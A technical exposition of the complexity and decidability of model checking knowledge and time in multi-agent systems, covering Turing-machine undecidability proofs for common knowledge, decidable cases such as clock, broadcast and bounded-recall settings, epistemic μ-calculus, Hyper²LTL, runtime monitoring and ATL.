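Indistinguishability is symmetric, so a chain can also go from a configuration to an earlier one, or even to one that the machine never enters when it runs from its start. The example machine has another instruction for state q5, which writes 1 over R, enters q2 and moves right. The configuration L 0 0 R B B with the head on R in q5 therefore has the same successor as the configuration in the table. From that successor, agent 2's link can lead to the intermediate word for either predecessor. Agent 1's link then leads from the q5 configuration's intermediate word to the q5 configuration itself.

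These detours do not affect the result. A machine accepts if it reaches a special accepting state, for which the program has no instructions. Suppose the machine goes from configuration X to configuration Y in one step. X is not accepting, since it has a successor, and Y is the only configuration that can follow it. The machine therefore eventually accepts from X exactly when it does from Y. This is true whether a chain crosses the step forwards or backwards, so either all the configurations in a chain lead to acceptance or none do. If a chain connects the starting configuration to an accepting one, the machine therefore accepts when run from the starting configuration.

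The argument would fail if an accepting configuration could have a successor. Suppose the starting configuration S and an accepting configuration A both led to a configuration Y. A chain could then go forwards from S to Y and backwards from Y to A, even if the machine never gets from S to A. A similar error could occur if the machine had a choice of instructions, because a chain could go back a step from Y and then forwards by a different choice.

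### What one trace can express

An atomic fact depends only on the current state, which here is the last cell of the word, so that cell must show whether the machine has accepted. Any machine can keep the marker R at the end of the tape it has used, as the example machine does, and return to R before it accepts. The fact acc is then true only when the word spells an ordinary configuration and its last cell contains both R and the head in the accepting state.

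Take a trace that spells the starting configuration. The formula

¬C¬acc

is true there if some chain of the two agents' links leads to a word where acc is true. This happens exactly when the machine accepts and uses as many cells as the trace has. If the trace is too short, the machine reaches the end of the tape and no intermediate word describes its next move. If the trace is too long, the machine accepts before R has reached the last cell, and acc is false.

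The formula has to be the dual of common knowledge. Shilov and Garanina's preprint has common knowledge itself, C, which would require every reachable word to be accepting. The starting configuration never is, because the machine has not yet taken a step there.

An algorithm can evaluate ¬C¬acc on any given trace, since a tape of fixed length has only finitely many configurations. The example machine has five symbols and eight states, so a six-cell tape has at most 6 × 8 × 5^6 = 750,000 configurations. This number grows exponentially with the length of the trace, but the halving method described earlier finds chains in polynomial memory.

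No algorithm can do much better than that. Van der Meyden proved in 1994 that there is a single environment with two agents, and a single fact p, for which deciding whether C p is true at a given trace is PSPACE-complete, as he recalls in *Algorithmic Verification for Epistemic Logic* (2003). A full account followed in a 1998 journal article. The construction above suggests why the problem is so hard even when the environment is fixed and only the trace changes. A PSPACE-complete problem can be solved by a machine that needs a number of cells no greater than a fixed power of the input's length. A trace can consist of the input followed by that many blank cells, and the chains from this trace then carry out the whole computation.

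### Searching over all lengths

No algorithm can compute, from a machine's program, a limit on how much tape the machine will need. If one could, it could also solve Turing's problem by trying every configuration within that limit. A formula that expresses "the machine accepts" must therefore cover traces of every length, which requires a temporal operator.

The obvious formula, F ¬C¬acc (EF ¬C¬acc in CTL), does not work as it stands because it does not require the trace to spell the starting configuration. Some trace in the environment spells an accepting configuration directly, so ¬C¬acc is true at that trace even if the machine never accepts from its start. Shilov and Garanina use EF in this way, and their sketch does not explain how to rule out such traces.

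"Until" can rule them out. It is enough to consider machines that start with the head on L and all the other cells blank, since a machine can begin by writing its own input on the tape. Let start be a fact that is true at two kinds of cell in ordinary configurations: a cell with L and the head in its first state, and a blank cell without the head. Let end be true at last cells. The formula is

start U (start ∧ end ∧ ¬C¬acc).

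On a run that satisfies the formula, *start* is true at every cell up to and including the last. The first cell must contain L, so it also contains the head in its first state. The remaining cells must be blank, because L cannot occur again. The run therefore encodes the starting configuration, and the rest of the formula expresses the condition that the machine accepts and uses exactly this many cells.

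Some run satisfies the formula if and only if the machine accepts. Since an LTL formula must be true on all runs, a model checker would receive the negation,

¬(start U (start ∧ end ∧ ¬C¬acc)).

The environment satisfies this formula exactly when the machine never accepts. An algorithm that always gave the right answer would therefore decide whether a Turing machine ever accepts. That problem is undecidable, so no such algorithm exists. For CTL, the same argument works with E in front of "until".

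"Until" is convenient but stronger than necessary, because EF is sufficient if the environment is modified. The modified environment has a second copy of each starting cell, with a mark that neither agent can see, and allows a marked cell only at the beginning of a word or directly after another marked cell. If the last cell of a trace is marked, all its cells are, so the trace spells the starting configuration. Neither agent can distinguish this trace from the unmarked version, so the same chains are available from it. If m is true at marked last cells, the formula is EF(m ∧ ¬C¬acc).

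The formula is the same for every machine and contains only one temporal operator and one common knowledge operator, which applies to a single atomic fact. Limiting the length or nesting of specifications does not make the problem decidable if the limits still allow this formula. Fixing the environment does not either, because it can be built for a universal machine, which can run any program written on its tape. A formula can then use repeated "next" operators to specify the program at the beginning of the tape.

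For this kind of formula, a program can at least confirm that a machine accepts, by evaluating ¬C¬acc on the starting configuration with two cells, then with three, and so on. Each check ends, and one eventually succeeds if the machine accepts. Otherwise the search runs forever, and no general method can determine in every case that it will never succeed.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

The proof uses two agents, unlimited memory, a temporal operator that ranges arbitrarily far into the future, and common knowledge. Removing any one of these makes linear-time model checking decidable. Engelhardt and colleagues proved this for a single agent and for the observational and clock views, allowing common knowledge in all three cases.

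| Agents | View | Temporal operators | Knowledge operators | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two or more | synchronous perfect recall | X and U | K_i and C_G | undecidable |
| one | synchronous perfect recall | X and U | K_1 | PSPACE-complete |
| two or more | observational or clock | X and U | K_i and C_G | PSPACE-complete |
| two or more | synchronous perfect recall | X only | K_i and C_G | PSPACE-complete |
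| two or more | synchronous perfect recall | X and U | K_i only | decidable, non-elementary |

With only agent 1, a chain can go from a configuration to the intermediate word that follows it, but no further. Agent 1 sees the old configuration in both, and following more of its links leads only to words that look the same to it. An algorithm then has to track only agent 1's finite information set. The chain needs the second agent's links to reach the next configuration.

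The problem is decidable when agents have limited memory. Under the observational view, an agent compares only the current states, which here are the last cells of the words. Two linked words can then differ everywhere else on the tape, so chains no longer follow the program, and an algorithm need only search the reachable states. If agents also have a clock, the algorithm can track the set of states possible at each tick. There are finitely many such sets, so they eventually repeat.

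The proof also fails if agents have a larger but finite memory. *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* points out that one can make such a memory part of the system's state, which reduces the problem to the case without memory. An agent that remembers its last thousand observations can compare only the last thousand cells. On a longer tape, its links could change the earlier cells in ways the program does not allow.

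If "next" is the only temporal operator, a formula that nests it at most n deep can refer to times at most n ticks ahead. Evaluated at the start of a run, the formula concerns traces with at most n + 1 cells. It can still describe computations that take exponentially many steps on a tape of that length, which is why the problem remains PSPACE-complete, but it cannot express whether the machine accepts on a tape of unspecified length.

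Undecidability depends on the search over all lengths, which a specification may require even if its formula contains no temporal operator. For example, checking whether C ¬acc is true at every trace that spells a starting configuration is also undecidable, because "every trace" has the same effect here as the operator G.

With only individual knowledge operators and no C, a formula needs a separate operator for each link of a chain. Each step of the machine takes two links, so expressing acceptance within n steps requires 2n nested knowledge operators that alternate between the agents. A machine visits at most n + 1 cells in n steps, so the formula also limits how much tape the machine can use.

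Removing C does not make the problem decidable if the language can still define common knowledge. *Model-checking an Epistemic μ-calculus with Synchronous and Perfect Recall Semantics* (2012) uses the same theorem to show that model checking is undecidable for a language with individual knowledge and fixed points, which together can define common knowledge.

The order of the operators also matters. When a program evaluates C F p (where p is an atomic fact) at the start of a run, each agent has made only one observation, so the chains lead only to other initial states. The program can find these by an ordinary search and then use LTL model checking to decide whether F p is true on every run that starts in one of them. In the undecidable formula, the temporal operator comes first, so the program may have to evaluate C after any number of observations, and the chains can be correspondingly long.

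### Why asynchronous recall needs no temporal operator

Under asynchronous perfect recall, where consecutive identical observations merge into one, model checking with common knowledge is undecidable even at a single given trace. Van der Meyden proved in 1994 that, for some fixed environment with two agents and some fixed fact p, no algorithm can decide whether C p is true at a given trace.

Under synchronous recall, all the words in a chain have the same length, so a temporal operator is needed to try different lengths. Under asynchronous recall, traces of different lengths can look the same to an agent, so with a small modification of the environment, the chain can change the length without a temporal operator.

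1. Colour the cells alternately black and white, and let both agents see the colours. Two neighbouring cells with the same symbol then look different, so the agents do not merge them.
2. Make one exception: agent 1 cannot see the colour of a blank cell. A row of blank cells gives it the same observation again and again, and these observations merge into one.
3. Let the machine write only other symbols in the cells it visits, so that blank cells occur only at the end of the tape.

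A trace of three cells can spell the starting configuration, with the head on L followed by two blanks, the second of which carries the end mark. Agent 1 observes L with the head, then a blank, then a blank with the end mark. It would observe the same if there were a thousand blanks before the last one, so its first link can lead to a starting configuration with as much tape as the machine will need. From there, the chain can follow the computation as before. Agent 2 sees all the colours, so its links never change the length of the tape.

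The extra links do not create false computations. Adding or removing blank cells at the end, or taking a step in either direction, does not change whether the machine would eventually accept with unlimited tape, so the answer is the same for every configuration along a chain. At the three-cell trace, ¬C¬acc is true exactly when the machine accepts (assuming it uses at least three cells, which any machine can be made to do).

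So no single algorithm can evaluate C at a given trace for every environment. To show that the problem is undecidable even in one fixed environment, as in van der Meyden's theorem, we can use a universal machine and encode its program in the given trace.

Undecidability under asynchronous recall also requires common knowledge, because model checking with K_i alone is decidable there too. Agent 1's first link can still lead to a tape of any length, but a formula with a fixed number of knowledge operators can describe only a fixed number of steps of the computation.

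## Which systems with memory or a clock can still be checked?

A program can still check common knowledge for agents with a clock, and for some groups of agents with perfect recall, if a finite system can replace the infinite set of traces. Engelhardt and colleagues developed a general method for this, which first replaces the original environment with an infinite one. Each state of the new environment is a point of the old one, and each agent observes its whole local state under the chosen view. The observational view of the infinite environment gives the agents the same knowledge as the chosen view of the original. The last step is to map the infinite environment onto a finite one without changing the truth of any formula.

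### Conditions on the map

The map must be a bisimulation between environments, as described earlier. Two of its conditions concern what the agents observe:

- If an agent cannot tell two points apart, it cannot tell their images apart.
- If an agent cannot tell the image of a point from some state u of the finite system, then u is the image of a point that the agent cannot tell from the original point.

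These two conditions preserve C_G because every chain of links in either system has a counterpart in the other, as in the earlier proof for bisimilar worlds. The second condition also ensures that a chain starting from the image of a point visits only images of points, so it cannot pass through an unreachable state, which could make the answer wrong.

A suitable finite system must record enough to determine what the agents cannot distinguish now and how this will change at the next tick. Such a system may not exist for two agents with perfect recall. None exists for the message system, because no two of the traces w d, w d d, w d d d and so on are bisimilar.

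### Adding a clock

Under the clock view, an agent needs to know which states are possible at the current time. The states of the finite system are therefore pairs (s, P), where s is the actual state and P is the set of all states the system could be in at that tick. P starts as the set of initial states, and each tick replaces it with the set of all successors of its members. An agent observes P along with what it usually observes of s. If the original system has ten states, at most 10·2^9 = 5,120 pairs can occur, because s always belongs to P.

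Often far fewer pairs occur. In the message system, P is {w} at the start and {w, t, d} at every later tick, which gives four pairs. But P can take a long time to repeat. Suppose a system consists of four separate cycles with 3, 5, 7 and 11 states, each with one possible starting state. The system has only 26 states, but P first repeats after 3·5·7·11 = 1,155 ticks.

A program that doesn't track P, the set of states the system could be in at the current tick, can give wrong answers. Huang and van der Meyden (2011) found such an error in an earlier algorithm for bounded model checking and described it in *The Complexity of Epistemic Model Checking*. In their example, the system either stays in state a forever or alternates between b and c, starting in b. The agent cannot tell a from b, and p is true only at b. The algorithm had to check whether the agent eventually knows, on every run, that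 p is false. It returned no, because on the run that stays in a, the agent's observation is always consistent with b. The correct answer is yes for an agent with a clock, because the system cannot be in b at tick 1. When P is tracked, the run that stays in a becomes a loop of two steps, from (a, {a, b}) to (a, {a, c}) and back.

Checking C_G at a pair (s, P) is easy because every link leaves P unchanged. A chain can therefore reach only the states in P, and with ten states it never needs more than nine links.

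### One agent with perfect recall

For a single agent with synchronous perfect recall, P is the agent's information set, which the program updates at each tick as described earlier. In the finite system, the agent observes P.

The construction also works in a system with many agents if the formula mentions the knowledge of only one of them, because the program can ignore what the others observe.

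### When all communication is public

With several agents, recording each agent's information set is not always enough, because the agents also reason about each other's information. Engelhardt and colleagues avoid this problem in broadcast environments, where agents may have private information but can communicate only by sending messages to everyone at once. A state has one shared part and a private part for each agent. Each agent observes its own private part and a public signal that is the same for all agents. An agent's update of its private part may depend only on what it observes, and must not affect the rest of the new state. Examples include card games such as bridge, where the players bid and play in the open, and processors on a bus that all receive every message.

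The finite system for a broadcast environment records the initial state, the current state and a table. For each possible initial state, the table lists the states the system could be in now, given all the public signals so far. An agent sees the table and its own observations of the initial and current states. With perfect recall, it also remembers its private states in between, but it learns nothing more about the other agents from them, because those states are compatible with any private events elsewhere that fit the same public signals.

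Suppose two players each hold a red or a black card. At tick 1, player 1 shows everyone her card, which is red, and at tick 2 she turns it face down again. From tick 1 on, the table excludes the two deals in which her card is black, so it is common knowledge that her card is red, even after she turns it over. Under the observational view, player 2 would no longer know this at tick 2.

Every link leaves the table unchanged because all the agents have the same public record. A chain can change only the initial and current states, so in a system with ten states it passes through at most 100 situations. In the undecidable case, the necessary chains can grow without limit.

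Some broadcast systems need only very short chains. In *Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems*, Lomuscio, van der Meyden and Ryan prove that if the agents in a broadcast system start with no information about each other's local states, then at every later point any combination of the agents' possible local states is consistent with the public record. This means two links can connect any two situations with the same public record. Agent 1's link leads to a situation where agent 2 has the same local state as in the target, and agent 2's link leads from there to the target. For example, before any card is shown, player 1 cannot tell red–red from red–black, and player 2 cannot tell red–black from black–black, so two links connect red–red to black–black. In these systems, C p is therefore equivalent to K_1 K_2 p.

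### Searching the finite system

The finite system may be exponentially larger than the original, so the algorithm does not list it. To store one of its states, a program needs roughly one bit per original state for the clock view or a single agent. For a broadcast environment it needs at most about the square of that number. The algorithm checks an LTL formula with knowledge operators as follows:

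1. As under the observational view, treat each outermost knowledge subformula as a new atomic fact, which leaves an ordinary LTL formula.
2. Search the finite system for a run on which that formula is false. If there is one, there is also one that eventually repeats a loop, and the halving method described earlier can find it while storing only a few states at a time.
3. At each state along the way, guess which of the new facts are true, and check the guesses. For K_i ψ, go through the states that look the same to agent i, and search for a run from one of them on which ψ is false. For C_G ψ, do the same for all the states that the group's links can reach.

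Step 3 runs the same algorithm on a shorter formula, so the recursion ends. The algorithm uses memory polynomial in the input size, so model checking is in PSPACE for the clock view, for one agent with synchronous perfect recall, and for broadcast environments with synchronous perfect recall. In the clock and broadcast cases, formulas may contain C_G for any group G. All three problems are PSPACE-complete, because model checking LTL is already PSPACE-complete without knowledge operators.

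### Why large models remain hard

Checking these systems is in the same complexity class as checking LTL, but it may be much harder in practice. The difficulty of LTL comes mainly from the formula, since for any fixed formula the checking time grows only linearly with the size of the model. But Engelhardt and colleagues prove that with a single knowledge operator and perfect recall, the problem can be PSPACE-hard even for a fixed formula.

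Their proof uses finite automata that may have a choice of next state. Such an automaton accepts a word if some sequence of choices ends in an accepting state, and deciding whether it accepts every word is PSPACE-complete. The environment has two kinds of run. Some runs only spell a word, while others also record the automaton's state as it reads the word. The agent sees the letters but not the automaton's state. Let *in* be true on runs that only spell a word, and *final* when the automaton is in an accepting state. The fixed formula is

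G(in → ¬K ¬final).

It is true if, after seeing any word, the agent considers it possible that the automaton has accepted that word. This holds exactly when the automaton accepts every word.

Under the clock view, checking fixed formulas can be hard for any level of the polynomial hierarchy. These levels correspond to questions such as "for all values of these variables, are there values of those variables that make this formula true?", with a fixed number of alternating blocks of "for all" and "there are". PSPACE includes such questions with any number of blocks.

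The proof represents the variables with cycles of different lengths. Suppose three variables have cycles of 3, 5 and 7 states, with positions numbered from 0, and each variable is true when its cycle is at an even position. At tick 8, the cycles are at positions 2, 3 and 1, so the first variable is true and the others are false. Every combination of positions occurs within 105 ticks, so every assignment of truth values does too. An agent that sees only the clock can work out the position in each cycle, so a formula about its knowledge can test the assignment for the current tick. The proof then uses temporal operators to search through the ticks. Further blocks require longer cycles and more nested temporal operators.

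Huang and van der Meyden mistakenly used this construction to argue that model checking CTL with knowledge is PSPACE-complete under the clock view. For a question of length n with k blocks, the construction may need about n^(2k+1) states. This is polynomial in n only if k is fixed, but a proof of PSPACE-hardness must cover questions with any number of blocks. *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* corrects the claim, which its own earlier conference version had repeated. The problem is in PSPACE and is hard for every level of the polynomial hierarchy, with or without C_G, but its exact complexity is unknown. The results for LTL and CTL* are unaffected, because model checking those logics is PSPACE-hard even without knowledge.

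### Formulas without "until"

Restricting the temporal operators can make the check easier. Huang and van der Meyden use the clock view and allow only the temporal operators EX and EF. Combining these with "not" gives AX and AG, so formulas can still express safety requirements such as the one on the two trains. They cannot express "until" in general, or that something must eventually happen on every path.

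For this language, including C_G, the problem is in P^NP. This class contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it can call a solver for NP problems, such as whether a Boolean formula has a satisfying assignment. For each state and subformula, the algorithm describes the times at which the system can be in that state with the subformula true, rather than building the sets P. These times eventually repeat with a fixed period. For example, in a cycle of three states, the system can be at position 2 at ticks 2, 5, 8 and so on, which the algorithm records as "2 plus a multiple of 3".

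Under synchronous perfect recall, model checking can be undecidable for formulas that combine C_G with EF, so "next" has to be the only temporal operator. Huang and van der Meyden describe the algorithms that the model checker MCK uses for such formulas. If the formula nests "next" at most d deep, MCK represents all possible beginnings of runs with d + 1 states as assignments to one set of Boolean variables. For example, 40 variables per state and d = 5 give 240 variables. MCK then computes C_G by the usual fixed-point iteration. The same method works for the clock view.

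### Agents that do not learn

Perfect recall means an agent never loses information. Halpern and Vardi also studied the opposite assumption, no learning, under which an agent that cannot tell two runs apart at some moment can never tell them apart later. More exactly, if an agent has the same local state at two points, it goes through the same sequence of local states from each point on, ignoring repetitions.

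The pump with the coloured lamp satisfies this assumption. Once the agent has seen whether the first lamp is green or amber, it can predict everything it will see. It can still come to know new facts, such as that the tank is full at tick 2, but only because time has passed. The message system does not satisfy the assumption, because the receiver cannot tell any two runs apart at the start but can later tell a run in which the message has arrived from one in which it has not.

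*On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* proves that model checking under synchronous perfect recall is in PSPACE, even with C_G, if the agents do not learn. In such systems, an agent cannot tell two traces apart exactly when they have the same length and it could not tell their initial states apart. A chain of traces, each indistinguishable from the next to some agent in G, therefore corresponds to a chain of initial states linked in the same way. To check C_G φ after five ticks, a program finds every initial state that such chains can reach from the current trace's initial state, then checks φ at every state the system could have reached from any of these in five ticks.

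The finite system needs a table of the possible current states for each initial state, much like the one for broadcast environments but without public signals. If there is only one initial state, all the agents always know the same things, so C_G φ is equivalent to K_i φ.

This assumption is much stronger than assuming public communication. It excludes any agent that receives information it could not have predicted, and most communication protocols exist to deliver such information.

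### Agents with limited memory

If agents have limited memory, a program can treat that memory as part of the system's state. If each agent remembers its last n observations, the size of the resulting system can grow exponentially with n.

Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Yu (2020), in *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic under Bounded Recall*, extended the model checker MCMAS to handle bounded recall. Their language has operators for individual knowledge, "everyone knows" and distributed knowledge, but not for common knowledge, so their experiments measure only the extra computation that memory requires.

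In one experiment, a sender transmits random numbers between 1 and N over an unreliable channel, and the receiver replies after getting N different numbers in N consecutive steps. For N = 3, the whole check took about 0.005 seconds when agents had no memory. When they remembered four earlier states, it took about 11 minutes, even though the model had only 555 reachable states out of the roughly 65 million its encoding allowed. For N = 4 with the same amount of memory, the program had not finished building the model after 5,000 seconds.

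Another experiment, with ten trains that share a tunnel, scaled much better. When the trains remembered three earlier states, the model had almost two billion reachable states, but the check took less than 14 seconds. The number of reachable states is therefore a poor guide to the running time. Belardinelli and colleagues consider the performance manageable on some benchmarks for memories of up to around ten states, but they report results only for memories of up to four.

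Checking agents with limited memory can also provide a partial test for agents with perfect recall. Belardinelli and colleagues prove that certain formulas that are true for the first kind of agent are also true for the second. In these formulas, "not" does not apply to knowledge operators, and every path quantifier means "on some path". The result holds for the knowledge operators because extra memory only removes links between situations that an agent cannot tell apart.

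The same reasoning extends to C_G, provided the agents' memory does not affect how the system runs. Any chain for agents with synchronous perfect recall is also a chain for agents who remember only their last few observations. So if C_G p is true at a trace for the agents with limited memory, it is also true at that trace for agents with synchronous perfect recall.

If C p is false for the forgetful agents, the test is inconclusive, and giving them more memory may not help. For example, if the message system can also start with the message delivered, agents with perfect recall have common knowledge of the delivery throughout the run that starts that way. Agents who remember only their last thousand observations lose that common knowledge after enough ticks. They can no longer rule out that the message arrived just before the period they remember, and a chain leads from there to traces where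 it has not arrived.

### Which cases are decidable?

The table gives the results for LTL with knowledge, where k ≥ 1 is the alternation depth of the formula. "Any" means there is no restriction on the system or the temporal operators.

| Memory | Restriction | With K_i and C_G | With K_i only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational view | any | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Clock view | any | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
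| Limited memory, given as finite-state machines | fixed number of agents | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Synchronous perfect recall | any | undecidable | (k − 1)-EXPSPACE-complete |
| Synchronous perfect recall | "next" only | PSPACE-complete | in PSPACE |
| Synchronous perfect recall | broadcast | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Synchronous perfect recall | no learning | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
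| Asynchronous perfect recall | any | undecidable | (k − 1)-EXPSPACE-complete |
| Asynchronous perfect recall | no learning | open | in (k − 1)-EXPSPACE |
| Either kind of perfect recall | one agent | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

For CTL, the problem is P-complete under the observational view and with limited memory. Its complexity lies between the polynomial hierarchy and PSPACE under the clock view and under synchronous perfect recall without learning.

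The open case in the table is asynchronous perfect recall without learning. Here, an agent cannot tell two traces apart exactly when it could not tell their initial states apart and its observation has changed the same number of times in both. This number can differ between agents. For example, in two traces that agent 1 cannot tell apart, agent 2's observation may have changed five times in one and seven in the other. A link for agent 2 may then lead to a trace with a different number of changes for agent 1, so a table of possible states for each initial state is no longer enough.

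The usual proof of undecidability does not settle the question either, because the agents in the systems it constructs do learn. In January 2024, *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* listed the decidability of the problem with C_G as open. Even without C_G, the gap between the known bounds is wide. The best lower bound for LTL is PSPACE-hardness, while the upper bound grows by an exponential with each alternation.

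## What happens in logics of fixed points, strategies and sets of executions?

Leaving C_G out of a specification language does not guarantee that model checking is decidable, because other operators can have the same effect. Fixed points and quantifiers over sets of executions can both define common knowledge. In logics of strategy, the chains of links behind common knowledge can matter even if a formula does not mention knowledge.

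### Fixed points

Formulas of the epistemic μ-calculus are built from atomic facts, "not", "and", AX, the operators K_i and fixed points. The formula μZ.φ denotes the least set Z of traces that equals the set where φ is true, and νZ.φ denotes the greatest. For example, EF φ is μZ.(φ ∨ EX Z). Common knowledge of φ between two agents is νZ.(φ ∧ K_1 Z ∧ K_2 Z), as in the fixed-point definition.

Write P_i φ for ¬K_i ¬φ, "agent i considers φ possible". The formula EF(m ∧ ¬C¬acc) from the Turing machine proof then becomes

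μY.((m ∧ μZ.(acc ∨ P_1 Z ∨ P_2 Z)) ∨ EX Y).

The inner fixed point defines the set of traces from which a chain leads to acceptance, and the outer one searches over all tape lengths. Model checking is therefore undecidable under synchronous perfect recall.

In *Model-checking an Epistemic μ-calculus with Synchronous and Perfect Recall Semantics*, Bozianu, Dima and Enea looked for formulas that a program can still check. The simplest restriction is to apply K_i only to closed formulas, in which every variable is bound by a fixed-point operator inside the formula. All formulas of CTL with individual knowledge satisfy this restriction. For instance, AG K_1 K_2 p is νZ.(K_1 K_2 p ∧ AX Z), where no knowledge operator applies to Z. The definition of common knowledge violates the restriction because it applies K_1 to Z, which is not a closed formula.

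Their larger decidable class allows knowledge operators to apply to formulas with open variables, but if the operators of two agents do so within the same loop, one agent must observe everything the other observes. Common knowledge between such a pair is easy to check. If agent 2 observes everything agent 1 observes, then any traces that agent 2 cannot tell apart also look the same to agent 1. Every link in a chain is therefore a link for agent 1, so C p is equivalent to K_1 p.

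Agents with unrelated observations may still appear in one formula if their loops are separate, as in νY.(p ∧ K_1 AX Y) ∧ νZ.(q ∧ K_2 AX Z).

The restriction comes from the algorithm, which adds information sets to the system as described earlier. If K_1 applies to a closed formula, the algorithm can replace that formula with an atomic fact and then build another system for the next agent. A formula with an open variable has no final value yet, because its value changes in each round of the fixed-point iteration, so all the knowledge operators in the loop must work on the same finite system. Bozianu, Dima and Enea prove that if agent 2 observes at least as much as agent 1, a system that suits agent 2 still suits agent 2 after the algorithm adds agent 1's information set. The problem remains non-elementary, as it already is for LTL with individual knowledge.

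### Sets of executions

A hyperproperty is a requirement on the whole set of a system's runs, which no single run can satisfy or violate alone. An example is that all runs produce the same output, so that the output reveals nothing about secret inputs. The logic HyperLTL expresses such requirements by adding quantifiers over runs to LTL. Suppose π ∼_i π′ means that agent i cannot tell run π from run π′. Then "on some run, agent i knows φ" is

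∃π ∀π′ (π ∼_i π′ → φ(π′)).

Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2023), in *Second-Order Hyperproperties*, explain that HyperLTL cannot express common knowledge because its quantifiers pick out runs one at a time. A formula has a fixed number of them, while a chain of links can have any length. Their language Hyper²LTL therefore adds quantifiers over sets of runs. On a run π, φ is common knowledge among agents 1 to n if

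A logic that can quantify over sets of executions can express that φ is common knowledge among agents 1, …, n on an execution π with the formula ∃X (π ∈ X ∧ ∀π′ ∈ X ∀π″ ((π′ ∼_1 π″ ∨ … ∨ π′ ∼_n π″) → π″ ∈ X) ∧ ∀π′ ∈ X φ(π′)). The formula is true when some set X contains π, contains every execution that at least one agent cannot distinguish from a member of X, and contains only executions that satisfy φ.

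The set X must contain π, and φ must be true on every run in X. If X contains a run, it must also contain every run that some agent cannot tell from it. Any such set includes every run reachable from π by a chain, so φ is true on all of those runs. Conversely, if φ is true on every reachable run, the set of reachable runs meets all three conditions.

This formula compares entire runs. To express what the agents know at a particular moment, a formula must compare runs only up to that moment. Beutner and colleagues show that every LTL formula with K_i and C_G under synchronous perfect recall can be translated into Hyper²LTL, so model checking Hyper²LTL is undecidable. Model checking HyperLTL is decidable, which is another reason why no algorithm can translate all formulas with C_G into HyperLTL.

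Beutner and colleagues identified some decidable cases, such as formulas that begin with "there are sets", followed only by "for all runs". The formula for common knowledge does not have this form, because its second condition puts "there is" after "for all". It requires that for every π′ in X and every π″ indistinguishable from π′, there is a run in X equal to π″.

#### How undecidable is it?

Some undecidable problems are harder than others. Beutner and colleagues proved that model checking Hyper²LTL is at least as hard as deciding whether a nondeterministic Turing machine can return to its starting state infinitely often, which is harder than deciding whether a machine halts. Frenkel, Regaud and Zimmermann (2023) sought the exact complexity in *The Complexity of Second-Order HyperLTL*, and the journal version of March 2026 settles the cases an earlier version had left open.

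They measure the difficulty against second-order and third-order arithmetic. Second-order sentences can quantify over natural numbers and sets of numbers, and third-order sentences can also quantify over sets of such sets. A run can encode a set of numbers, namely the ticks at which p is true, so a set of runs can encode a set of sets of numbers.

| Sets of runs that a formula can quantify over | Model checking |
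|---|---|
| none (HyperLTL) | decidable, non-elementary |
| any (Hyper²LTL) | as hard as truth in third-order arithmetic |
| only the smallest or largest sets that meet a condition | as hard as truth in third-order arithmetic |
| only least fixed points | as hard as truth in second-order arithmetic |

Common knowledge needs only the last kind of set. If φ is true throughout some set that meets the first two conditions on X, it is true throughout the smallest such set, which a fixed-point iteration defines. The classification describes the hardest formulas in each language, and a program can still answer many individual questions about common knowledge.

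#### A partial algorithm

Beutner and colleagues' model checker HySO approximates the smallest suitable set from both sides, using automata that accept infinite runs:

1. To approximate it from below, start with the empty set and repeatedly add the runs that the conditions require.
2. To approximate it from above, look for a set to which the conditions would add nothing. Any such set contains the smallest one. The program finds candidates by automata learning, which builds an automaton from examples and counterexamples.
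3. Evaluate the rest of the formula. Use the larger set where the formula refers to all runs in X, and the smaller set where it requires some run in X to exist.

If this does not prove the formula or its negation, the program improves the approximations and tries again. Any answer it gives is correct, but it may run forever.

One test uses a run that shows a for n ticks and then d forever. Agent 1 observes only a and d, and agent 2 only c and d. Agent 2 would not notice if the last a were b instead, and agent 1 would not notice if that b were c. Repeating these two steps leads to a run in which only the first a remains. So the agents have common knowledge that a is true at the first tick, but not that it is true at the second if n is at least 2. HySO confirmed the fact about the first tick after 2n − 1 rounds, one for each run in the chain. This took 3.8 seconds for n = 10 and 103 seconds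 for n = 100.

HySO also checked whether, after m rounds of the muddy children puzzle, it is common knowledge which children are muddy. With four children, the check took 2.7 seconds for one round, where the answer is no, and 1.2 seconds for four rounds, where it is yes.

Step 1 is not enough if the set is infinite and each round adds only a few runs. In another test, which does not involve agents, an event occurs at the first tick and can repeatedly move one tick earlier or later. Since the event can end up at any tick, the iteration never finishes. HySO used automata learning to prove in about a second that the event occurs at most once in every run of the set.

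### Monitoring a running system

A monitor needs no model of the system, because it watches executions as they happen. *Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties* (Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) adapts Hyper²LTL to finite traces for monitoring and considers two situations.

If the monitor watches a fixed number of traces in parallel, quantifiers over sets of traces add no expressive power. With five traces, for instance, a formula can refer to any set of them by using five variables for single traces. Existing HyperLTL methods are therefore sufficient.

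If traces arrive one after another without limit, some formulas never allow a definite answer, and no algorithm can always recognise which formulas these are. A monitor can establish that φ is not common knowledge once the observed traces contain a chain to one where φ is false, because later traces cannot remove the chain. It can never confirm that φ is common knowledge, because the next trace might complete such a chain.

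The researchers tested their tool MoSo on a version of the message system. MoSo found the violation in half a second with 35 traces of 20 ticks, but needed nearly four minutes with 155 traces of 80 ticks. On the muddy children puzzle with nine children, it took 0.4 seconds. That speed depended on writing common knowledge as a fixed point. When the formula used an unrestricted quantifier over sets, MoSo may have had to try every subset of the traces, and it exceeded a one-minute limit with only four children.

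### What a coalition can achieve

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) extends CTL to describe what groups of agents can bring about. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ means the agents in coalition A have strategies that guarantee ψ, whatever the other agents do. With perfect recall, a strategy gives an agent's next action after each trace, and it must give the same action after any two traces the agent cannot tell apart.

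Malvone (2023), in *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems*, summarises how the difficulty of model checking ATL depends on the agents' information and memory. The problem is P-complete if all agents see the whole state, and P^NP-complete if they see only part of it and act on their current observation alone. If they see only part of the state but have perfect recall, it is undecidable, as Dima and Tiplea proved in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) by simulating Turing machines. With three agents, it is undecidable even for the single formula ⟨⟨{1, 2}⟩⟩G p.

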